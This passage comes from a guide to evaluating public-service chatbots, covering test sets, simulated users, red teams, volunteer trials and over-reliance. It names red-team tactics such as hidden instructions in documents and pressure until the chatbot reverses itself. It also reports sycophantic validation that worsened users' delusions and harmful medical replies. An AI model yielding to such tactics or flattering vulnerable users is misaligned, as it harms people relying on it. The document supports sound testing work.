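| Wrongly refused | The chatbot turns away a question within its scope | Loosen a filter or an instruction |

A wrong reply can have two causes, as when the search misses the right page and the model makes up an answer. Staff can separate them by pasting in the right page and asking again. If the reply is now correct, the search was at fault.

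Repairs can also cause new faults. An instruction that stops the model inventing things may make it refuse more questions it should answer, so staff should rerun the whole set after each repair. They should also keep some questions out of the repair work, because after several rounds a chatbot may do well on the questions that guided the repairs and no better on others. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes how Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, went from 70% accuracy with one OpenAI model to 90% with the next, and then to 99% after its makers improved the retrieval, filtered replies and added legal checks. A figure like 99% is much stronger evidence if it comes from questions the makers had not used before.

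### Alaska's probate chatbot

The Alaska Court System planned to spend three months on the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), but the project took well over a year. The court wanted a cheap version of its family law helpline, whose staff talk callers through their own situations. LawDroid, a legal technology company, built AVA with help from an NCSC grant, and AVA was meant to answer only from the court's own probate material. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reported in February 2025 that AVA was in its final testing phase and that the team was still comparing an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one. The court launched AVA in January 2026.

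For the main test, the team wrote 91 questions. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, team members asked AVA each question, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then refined the system. Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that these questions revealed that AVA was inferring incorrect legal principles.

In its best-known error, AVA answered the question "Where do I get legal help?" by suggesting the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza, an NCSC consultant on the project, told NBC News that hallucinations occurred whichever model the team used (*Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, 2026). The legal help question is not on the list that Court Leader published. That list has 89 numbered items instead of 91, so the question may be one of the missing two,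 or somebody may have asked it outside the formal test.

Early versions of AVA also offered condolences. The team removed them after people who tried it said they were tired of hearing condolences from everyone.

Running and grading 91 questions took too much staff time, so the team settled on a core set. It had 15 questions according to the podcast's page and 16 according to NBC News, and the short list that Court Leader published has 16. The court's Jeannie Sato said the set combined questions AVA had answered wrongly, complicated questions, and basic ones that people would probably ask often. Such a set is a sensible way to check whether old faults have come back. LawDroid's founder, Tom Martin, expects to need regular checks as suppliers release new models and retire old ones.

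However, the short list cannot replace the long one. It leaves out the long list's questions about fishing permits, heirs nobody can find, relatives who refuse to leave the house, theft and domestic violence. It also leaves out the requests for AVA to act as the user's lawyer, so the 16 questions would not reveal whether a new model had begun to agree to such requests. They contain hardly any rewordings, so they cannot test whether AVA copes with different ways of asking the same thing.

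The numbers are also very small. Even 16 right answers out of 16 would be compatible with an error rate of 17%. That figure holds only for a random sample, and the team chose these questions partly because AVA had failed them and LawDroid had since worked on the replies. If one answer in a hundred were harmful, 91 randomly drawn questions would have a 60% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, and 16 would have a 15% chance. The team could have kept some of the long list's breadth by adding ten randomly chosen questions from it to each run of the short list.

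Testing led the team to lower its goal for AVA. Stacey Marz, the court's administrative director, said before the launch that the team had wanted AVA to match the court's human facilitators but had lowered that goal because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The public version gives information about Alaskan probate and does not tell people what to do in their own case. Every answer links to the court pages it draws on, and Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* tells users to check those pages. Butler (2026), in *When courts meet GenAI*, notes that the court kept its warnings even after so much testing, though they help only people who act on them.

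It is unclear how well AVA has worked since then. The court keeps transcripts of the questions and answers and says that an outside organisation may audit them and publish a report, but no accuracy or usage figures seem to have appeared. The closest comparison is Nevada's chatbot for family law and probate, which Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues (2026) examined in *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*. Duke Law reports that they graded the answers in 1,462 real sessions and rated about 46% helpful and actionable and 1% harmful. Among other things, they recommended that the chatbot get better at recognising dangerous situations and suggest calling the emergency services or child protection. Alaska tested for such situations in its long list, with a question about a violent husband, but does not in its short list.

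### Answers that change from day to day

AVA's developers also struggled with inconsistent replies, which a test on a single day can miss. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. For the first report, they annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

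Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Answers were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped answering coherently. Inconsistency seems to have been less common than out-of-date or over-general answers, despite the report's title. The Open Data Institute found more inconsistency in CitizenQuery-UK, its benchmark of questions about government services, and reports extremely high variance in every model it tested, with a "long tail" of poor answers.

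The council can learn more from daily testing if it asks each question several times a day. If the chatbot gives the wrong bin day in all five tries on Sunday and the right one in all five on Monday, something has probably changed in between, such as a web page or the supplier's model. If each day's replies are a mix of right and wrong, the likely cause is the randomness in how models choose their words, and waiting will not help.

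### Simulated conversations

Lists of single questions also miss faults that develop over a conversation. A fixed script is a poor test for these faults, because what a person types next depends on the last reply. Testers can instead use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person using the system.

Weilnhammer and colleagues used simulated users to test how nine models from 2024 and 2025 respond to people with mental-health problems. Their method, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission to do something risky, to make 30 user profiles. A simulated user with each profile talked to each model three times, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The simulated users tried to draw out harmful replies while staying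 in character, and never asked outright for instructions for self-harm or violence. Another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were highest for the profiles with psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also rose as conversations went on, which a test of single questions could not have detected. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue from there. The chatbot's replies were less worrying over the next five exchanges. The worrying replies often did something that would normally be kind, such as validating a user's feelings, but reinforced the beliefs that were making the person ill.

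The models' average scores differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and done the scoring, the researchers tested Claude again with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's average rose to 1.90. They think this rules out favouritism, but they compare Claude's 1.90 with the 3.02 that GPT-5 received from Anthropic's models, so the two scores come from different testers.

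The doctors found the simulated users' messages believable, rating their realism 4.15 out of 5 on average. Trials with people are still needed to learn whether simulated users predict what real ones will do. The researchers call their results a "risk floor", meaning that real conversations hold risks beyond those they found. Real conversations may involve more kinds of harm, but it is doubtful that harm occurs more often in them, because most people who talk to a chatbot are not trying to make it fail. The researchers also tested the models through the API, without the filters and instructions of the public products.

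Simulated residents would let the council cheaply test conversations in which the danger emerges late. A simulated resident might ask about a bulky-waste collection and mention only in the fourth message that the item is a cracked sheet from a 1960s garage, which may contain asbestos.

### Red teams

A red team is a group of people who try to make the system fail. The council tells them which outcomes it fears most, such as dangerous advice, leaked personal details or an offensive reply that ends up in the local newspaper, and lets them look for ways to produce one. They can change their approach after each reply and follow up anything odd. They may disguise a forbidden request, contradict the chatbot until it changes its answer, or hide instructions in a document it will read. They can also find features that are harmless alone but cause harm in combination.

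The best teams include people who know the subject and the residents as well as people who know the software. A phone operator may know that callers often mistake asbestos for plasterboard, which a security specialist would probably not think of. Members should record every attempt so that staff can repeat it and add successful attacks to the scripted set.

Red teaming does not show how often the public will encounter a failure. If a team breaks the chatbot in 30 of 200 attempts, that 15% reflects the team's skill and persistence. A team that finds no failures may have been unlucky, short of time or unimaginative. Weilnhammer and colleagues add that red teaming is laborious and hard to standardise, and that human testers may settle into stock tactics that don't resemble real conversations.

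All these methods find only the failures that somebody thought to look for, whether in writing the questions or in grading the answers. The Alaska chatbot's condolences contained no legal error, so a lawyer checking the replies against a reference answer would have had no reason to mark them down. The team learned that the condolences were a fault when people used the chatbot and complained about them.

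## Controlled experiments with volunteers

In a scripted test, council staff write the questions, and they know which details the chatbot needs. A resident may leave out a crucial detail or misread a correct reply. Suppose the chatbot can explain how to get rid of an old fridge 95% of the time if it knows that the resident lives in a flat, and never otherwise. If 80% of residents mention the flat, and 85% of those who receive the right answer notice it and act on it, the share who do the right thing is:

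0.80 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 65%

A model that never made mistakes would raise this only to 68%, unless it also asked residents where they live. The council has to watch people use the chatbot to find out how much of its accuracy it keeps in conversation.

### Separating the model from its user

The council can give the same tasks to the chatbot alone, with a full description of each task, to volunteers who use the chatbot, and to volunteers who use whatever they normally would, such as the council's website. Suppose the chatbot alone gets 95% of tasks right, the volunteers with the chatbot 65%, and the other volunteers 75%. The drop from 95% to 65% is the accuracy lost when people use the chatbot to do the tasks. The difference between 65% and 75% means that residents would do better without the chatbot, which the council could not have learned without the second group of volunteers.

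Researchers have to assign volunteers to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. If volunteers chose for themselves, confident computer users might pick the chatbot, and they would probably have done well with the website too.

Measuring how well people's usual methods work is also useful. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, asked 5,000 American adults to judge descriptions of illnesses before and after an internet search. Searching slightly improved their diagnoses but made no difference to their judgment of how urgently the person needed care. A medical chatbot could therefore outperform a search engine without being very good.

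### The Oxford study of medical advice

One in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026). Research on whether this helps has often relied on what people say they would do. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of chatbots for assessing symptoms and managing one's own care, and most of their evidence was self-reported.

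Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, instead measured what people decided. Their trial, released as a preprint in 2025 and later published in Nature Medicine, had 1,298 online participants chosen to resemble the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage (Reuters, 2026). In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted.

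The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3 and a third used Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use any source, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and most used a search engine. All the participants then said what condition might explain the symptoms in the scenarios and where the person described should seek help. The researchers had registered their plan before the trial, so they could not choose whichever analysis looked best afterwards. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

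| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | more than 56% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | about 44% |
| People using their usual means | more than 40% (search users) | no significant difference from people using a model |

People with a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do. The difference in diagnosis between search users and chatbot users was statistically meaningful, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the source of most of these figures.

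Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. His explanation fits the results for diagnosis better than those for the next step, which is the decision that matters most to someone with a brain haemorrhage. If every participant had followed the advice the models gave when tested alone, more than 40% would still have chosen the wrong next step.

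The trial had only ten scenarios, so its percentages are a rough guide to illness in general. The comparison between groups is more reliable because every group used the same scenarios.

### Where the conversations broke down

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. Bean and colleagues report that many users did not know what information the models needed. Mahdi says that people tend to share information gradually rather than all at once.

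Participants also missed many correct diagnoses that the chatbots gave them. *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Gavi article by a GP who co-authored the study, explains that chatbots frequently mentioned the right condition during the conversation, but participants did not always notice it or remember it when they gave their final answer. The replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, and users had trouble telling them apart.

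Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to get help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal. The word "suddenly" matters to a doctor, so the wording may well explain the difference. But with only one reply to each message, the difference could also be due to chance. The researchers could have tested this by sending each message fifty times.

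In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 real conversations about health and found that people left out context there too, and asked leading questions that invite a model to agree. This makes it unlikely that the Oxford participants left things out only because they were playing a part, although someone with a real headache does know more about it than a scenario contains and has more reason to mention it. The study did not measure how often missing context or leading questions led to bad decisions.

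Grading conversations is harder than grading single answers. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters used a checklist for judging doctors' manners to score some of the longest of the Oxford study's 1,800 conversations. When a model failed to respond, one rater interpreted it as a technical fault and the other as hostility. A council should have its graders discuss a few sample conversations before they grade the rest.

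### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones are far more capable. But no published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with newer models and members of the public, so nobody has shown that the gap between model and user has narrowed. The GP who wrote for Gavi argues that studies of newer models in triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest that the same problems remain.

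Those studies mostly test models alone. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* reports on 16 ChatGPT models that each assessed 45 cases ten times. The best scored 78%, and newer models were not better overall. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports on six more recent models. On cases written in natural language, they scored 78.7% when they could answer freely and 84.4% when they had to choose a letter. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, sent people to less urgent care than they needed in 51.6% of responses to emergencies. It made this mistake on one of the four basic versions of those cases, but four cases are too few to estimate its true error rate well. These results do not measure how much of a model's advice a worried person would understand or follow.

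The closest thing to a repeat is a Chinese trial that finished in July 2025. Its registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), lists a target of 6,360 adults. Each participant read one of 48 cases, made a guess, and then used either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine before answering again. The first guess lets researchers measure how much each tool changed a person's answer, and 48 cases represent the range of illnesses better than ten. Doctors and several models also assessed the cases. No results seem to have been published.

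The researchers registered the Chinese trial four months after it ended, so the registration cannot prove that they chose their measures beforehand. They also excluded people who finished in under three minutes in the search group, but under six minutes in the DeepSeek group. Excluding more of the hasty people from the DeepSeek group partly undoes the random assignment and could make DeepSeek look better than it is.

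Evidence from real use is no more reassuring. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines conversations from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The share of conversations that the researchers rated high-risk rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The newer models may have given worse advice, or people may have asked them about more serious problems. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody assigned the models at random.

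Several researchers think the remedy is for models to ask more questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague worry and a description that a doctor could use. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In an old study that the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes the problem to training, which teaches a model to continue the text in front of it and to please its users, but not to notice missing information. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that developers could train or instruct models to ask.

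*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a chatbot built to ask clarifying questions, which it did in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary chatbot. When 130 Americans tried both on their own health questions, they found the questioning chatbot more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they were neutral about which they would use next time. The researchers measured satisfaction, not whether people reached the right decision, and people can be satisfied with a chatbot yet still decide wrongly. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences in quality between three models' replies, while ten laypeople rated them all about equally well. Those groups are tiny, but a council should still be wary of using a satisfaction survey to decide whether a trial moves to its next stage.

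People with some training may get much more from a model than untrained people do. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those without one 32.4%. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model were correct and none of those without one were. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a sensible diagnosis in a list, which many of the Oxford participants had trouble doing. A council that tests its chatbot on its own phone operators could therefore get a far better result than its residents would.

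### Simulated users as a substitute

According to Nature Asia, the Oxford researchers concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated interactions predicted the problems that arose with human users. Using language models in place of volunteers avoids slow recruitment, but it can miss these problems if the simulated users describe their symptoms too clearly or take in every detail of a reply.

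Language models are better at predicting the overall direction of an experiment than how an effect differs between groups. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. For example, a main effect would be that a warning makes people check the chatbot's answers more often, and an interaction would be that the warning works on younger residents but not older ones. Councils need to know about both, because a warning that works on average may fail the people most at risk.

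Simulated participants can also produce the wrong finding. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports an experiment on inferring people's writing preferences, run with people and then with GPT-4o in their place. GPT-4o lacked some of the people's biases and had others of its own, and the two versions led to different conclusions. The researchers present this as a cautionary tale but do not reject simulation altogether.

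*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tests a more modest use, in which models trained on human data supplement a real randomised trial. The models made the trial's estimates slightly more precise, but no more than ordinary statistical modelling of the same survey answers did. The two most impressive matches with human results came from models that may have been trained on the published papers. The paper also cites growing evidence that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes its answers less varied than those of real people.

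The council can still use simulated residents to find faults, but they are much less suited to estimating how many real residents will end up with the right answer.

### Consultants with one task inside the boundary and one outside

The Oxford participants did worse with a chatbot even though the models alone did well. People can also do worse because the task is beyond the model and they don't realise it, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They circulated their paper in 2023, when there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professionals' work, according to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026). *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* popularised the idea of jaggedness and was published in a journal in March 2026.

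Every consultant first did a task without AI, to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well. About half the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, a task that GPT-4 could handle. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. On average, graders gave the work 4.4 out of ten without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the introduction.

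The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with the company's staff included details that changed the answer. The researchers tested the task beforehand to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

| | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence score |
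|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and introduction | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 were right less often, but their recommendations seemed more coherent. A manager who judged the reports by how well they read would have preferred those from the groups that made more mistakes.

The introduction improved people's work on the shoe task but seems to have worsened it on the brand task, perhaps by giving them more confidence in the tool. The evidence for that harm is weaker than the table suggests, because with about 120 people in each group, the true effect on the brand task could be anywhere from a loss of 22 percentage points to a gain of one. It would still be unwise for the council to assume that a training video will make residents more careful.

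Because the researchers chose the brand task so that GPT-4 would fail it, the experiment shows that such tasks exist and that experts can fail to spot them, but not how common they are. The consultants also used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and a current model might well solve the brand task. The researchers expect the boundary of what models can do to keep moving, so users have to keep relearning where it lies.

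It is also uncertain who gains most from AI. On the shoe task, the consultants with the lower baseline scores improved most. The paper compares this with a study of small businesses in Kenya, in which strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak ones did worse with it. A council could learn which pattern applies to its volunteers by giving them a baseline task too.

### What people infer from one good answer

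The consultants were told to use GPT-4 on a set task, but residents will decide for themselves what to ask. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that choice. An ordinary test measures a model's accuracy as

Σ p(x) × t(x)

where x is a question, p(x) is its share of the test, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. In use, p(x) gives way to h(x), the share of that question among those people choose to ask this model, which depends on what they think it can do. Suppose the chatbot gets 95% of questions about bins right and 40% of questions about council tax. If one question in ten is about council tax, its accuracy is 89.5%. If good answers about bins encourage people to ask about council tax three times as often, accuracy falls to 78.5% although the chatbot has not changed.

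A more capable model can do worse in practice if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. People who see the limits of the arithmetic model will use it only for arithmetic. If they conclude that the other model is good at all mathematics, they will give it single-variable problems and get wrong answers.

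To learn how people generalise, the researchers asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw the model's reply to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. Most random pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimate, so the researchers used a small language model to find pairs that probably would.

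The same small model predicted fairly well when people would change their minds. It estimated that a wrong answer changes people's expectations about another question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32% of the time. Failure on an easy question lowers their expectations for hard ones, while success on an easy question has little effect. This seemingly sensible reasoning misleads people about a model that can answer hard questions but fail easy ones. In one example from the survey, people who saw Llama-2 correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong.

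The researchers then compared eight models on how well their abilities matched people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, ranked first when trusting a wrong answer was treated as equally bad as rejecting a right one. It ranked last when trusting a wrong answer was treated as 99 times as bad. The researchers conclude from this that larger models can give people false confidence.

The idea is important, but this result is weaker than it sounds. In the high-stakes comparison, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale also adjusts for how many questions each model gets wrong, so a model that makes fewer errors can rank lower if people trust those errors slightly more. GPT-4's lower score doesn't necessarily mean its users would have received more wrong answers in total. Participants also judged an unnamed model, and the small language model estimated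 their beliefs about most questions. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that people may generalise differently as they get used to AI. Two more years of daily use may well have changed people's expectations, in either direction.

A volunteer trial can test whether people will ask a chatbot questions outside its scope. After volunteers have used a council's chatbot for a few tasks about bins, the council gives them new tasks on other subjects and lets them choose between the chatbot and the phone line. If they take council tax questions to the chatbot, which cannot answer them, the council knows that the interface has to make the chatbot's scope clearer.

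### Making a volunteer trial more realistic

Volunteers lose nothing by being wrong, so they may read less carefully than someone who faces a fine. They may also try harder than usual because they know somebody is watching. Boston Consulting Group gave its consultants a reason to care by linking the results to their annual bonuses. The council could offer a voucher for each correct answer. It could also ask volunteers to find their own collection day after the next bank holiday instead of an imaginary resident's, so that they would know the details the chatbot needs. Staff could still check the answer.

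Published studies can also lag behind the models in use. The Oxford researchers tested models from late 2024 and published in February 2026. A council can run its trial in three weeks and act on the result while it still uses the same version of the model. If it keeps the tasks, it can repeat the trial when the supplier changes the model. It should recruit a new control group each time, because the website and the volunteers will have changed too.

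The hardest problem for a small organisation is finding enough volunteers. If the council splits forty volunteers into two groups of twenty, and 70% succeed with the chatbot and 60% with the website, the margin of error on that ten-point difference is about 29 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point difference, the council would need roughly 356 people in each group.

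A council can get more data from forty volunteers by giving each of them ten tasks, five with the chatbot and five with the website, in random order. That produces 200 results for each tool and cuts the margin of error to about nine points, if the results are independent. They won't be entirely independent, because the same tasks recur and people learn as they go. Several councils that rent the same chatbot could run one larger trial together, each contributing tasks and volunteers.

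## Measuring over-reliance during a trial

A volunteer may end up with the wrong bin day by believing a wrong answer from the chatbot or by ignoring a right one. The council needs to count these failures separately, because a stronger warning might stop people believing right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Two rates

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that users accept, and under-reliance is the share of right answers that they reject:

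over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

Suppose the council's volunteers receive 200 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The chatbot's accuracy is 90%, but over-reliance is 15/20, or 75%, and under-reliance is 9/180, or 5%. The council needs both rates, because a volunteer who accepts everything has an under-reliance of zero. These volunteers accepted 95% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. Even if all five who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one, only 176 of the 200 cases, or 88%, would end with the right answer. That is slightly worse than the 90% they would have reached by accepting every answer.

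The council also has to define what counts as accepting the chatbot's answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a feeling. A resident in a hurry may distrust the chatbot and still put the bin out on the day it gave. In a volunteer trial, the simplest test of acceptance is whether the volunteer's final answer matches the chatbot's.

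### Letting volunteers answer first

A matching answer does not prove that the chatbot influenced anyone, since the volunteer may have believed the same thing already. Researchers deal with this by asking people to answer first, showing them the model's answer, and letting them switch. They then count only the cases in which the two answers differed:

over-reliance = switches from a right answer to the model's wrong one / cases where the user began right and the model was wrong

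under-reliance = refusals to switch to the model's right answer / cases where the user began wrong and the model was right

Suppose eight of the 15 volunteers who accepted a wrong answer had already given that answer themselves. The other 12 volunteers who saw a wrong answer began with the right one, and seven of them switched, so over-reliance by this measure is 7/12, or 58%. If 45 volunteers began with a wrong answer and saw a right one, and nine of them did not switch, under-reliance is 9/45, or 20%, instead of 5%.

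For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the model:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (model's answer − first answer)

If a resident guesses that a bulky-waste collection costs £20, then sees the chatbot's answer of £40 and settles on £35, they have given the advice a weight of 0.75.

Answering before seeing the advice makes people think harder, which is part of the design's purpose. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) chose it in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* because paid online participants have little stake in a question and may accept almost any advice shown with it. But residents usually ask the council's chatbot because they have no answer of their own, so the simpler design, which shows the advice with the question, is closer to how they will use it. The answer-first design is better for measuring the chatbot's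 influence.

### Why a more accurate chatbot is harder to test

The 75% over-reliance rate in the council's example is based on only 20 wrong answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 89%. If the chatbot's accuracy rose to 98%, 200 answers would contain about four wrong ones. If volunteers accepted three of those, the rate would still be 75%, but the interval would run from 30% to 95%. The council would need about 1,000 answers to see 20 wrong ones at 98% accuracy, and about 4,000 at 99.5%.

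Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as models improve, their remaining mistakes look more convincing, so measuring over-reliance becomes more important. That seems plausible, though the total harm could still fall. If accuracy rises from 90% to 98% and over-reliance rises from 75% to 90%, the share of answers that mislead someone drops from 7.5% to 1.8%. The council would want both figures, because the people who are still misled will be less prepared.

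### Planted errors

The remedy is to plant wrong answers in the trial and see whether volunteers notice them. If each of the council's forty volunteers receives ten answers, one of them a planted error, the council gets 40 observations of over-reliance however good the chatbot is. If 30 volunteers accept the error, the interval for the acceptance rate runs from 60% to 86%. Because each volunteer contributes only one observation, clustering does not widen this interval as it does others.

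The best planted errors are wrong replies that the chatbot gave in the scripted tests, because errors invented by staff may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The trial should not include too many, because volunteers who catch several will start to doubt every reply. Some experiments make half the answers wrong, which is efficient but gives people a far worse model than they would use in practice.

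In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers planted clinically significant errors in its suggestions to a randomly chosen group. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice did significantly worse. Doctors evidently remained susceptible to bad advice after the training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

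The cases were fictitious, so no patient could come to harm. In a live service, a planted error would deceive somebody who had come for help. A wrong bin day might make a resident miss a collection, and wrong advice about asbestos could injure them. A correction sent an hour later may be too late. Consent does not fully solve this, because residents cannot really agree unless they know that some answers are deliberately wrong, and once they know, they will check more than usual.

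The council should therefore plant errors only in made-up tasks. It can tell volunteers beforehand that some answers may be inaccurate, and go through the right answers with them before they leave. Even in these tasks, it should avoid planting errors about asbestos, because a volunteer might remember the wrong advice and forget the correction. In live use, staff can study the errors that occur anyway. When they find a wrong answer in the transcripts, they can phone the resident to correct it and ask what he or she did. This produces fewer observations but adds no harm.

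### What GOV.UK Chat's users believed

Counting accepted errors does not explain why people accept them. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the UK government's website, learned some of the reasons while testing GOV.UK Chat, its chatbot for questions about government services. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users dismissed the risk of error because they associated the GOV.UK name with credibility and a duty of care. A council's name might have a similar effect.

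GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes further misunderstandings. Some users thought an answer could be wrong only if they had worded the question badly. Some thought it could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK. Others expected to spot any mistake themselves. People who expect this can read a warning, agree with it and still not check anything. A council could test this belief by asking volunteers whether they would notice a wrong answer and then showing them one.

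The team first put its warning in a short notice on the start page, then on a separate page before the chat began, but neither worked well enough. Finally, it moved the warnings into the chat as timed messages, so that users could read each one before the next appeared. The messages explained hallucination and warned that wrong information could sound confident. Users then had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The team described errors as a limitation of all generative AI so that users would not think the problem was specific to GOV.UK Chat. Under each answer, a "check this answer" feature linked to the pages the chatbot had used.

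After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that GOV.UK Chat could give inaccurate information. GDS says this was much higher than in earlier tests, but those tests asked about it slightly differently, which may account for some of the rise. The figure also does not measure how many of the participants who understood the risk checked the chatbot's answers.

GDS has since shortened the introduction because phone screens have less room, according to *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). New users now see three screens, one of which says that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. The designers believe the shorter text is just as clear, but GDS does not seem to have published a new figure for how many users understand the risk.

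Much depends on whether people follow that advice. GDS's *DSIT*, an official record of the app trial, lists the user as the human reviewer, who can see the source pages and is expected to check them.

### Do links and warnings work?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how links to sources affect reliance in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI system called Theta also answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and mostly accurate sources, some with both and some with neither.

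| What came with the answer | Participants who accepted it when it was right | Participants who accepted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any links or explanation, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The differences between the rows are more informative. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and ten percentage points less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

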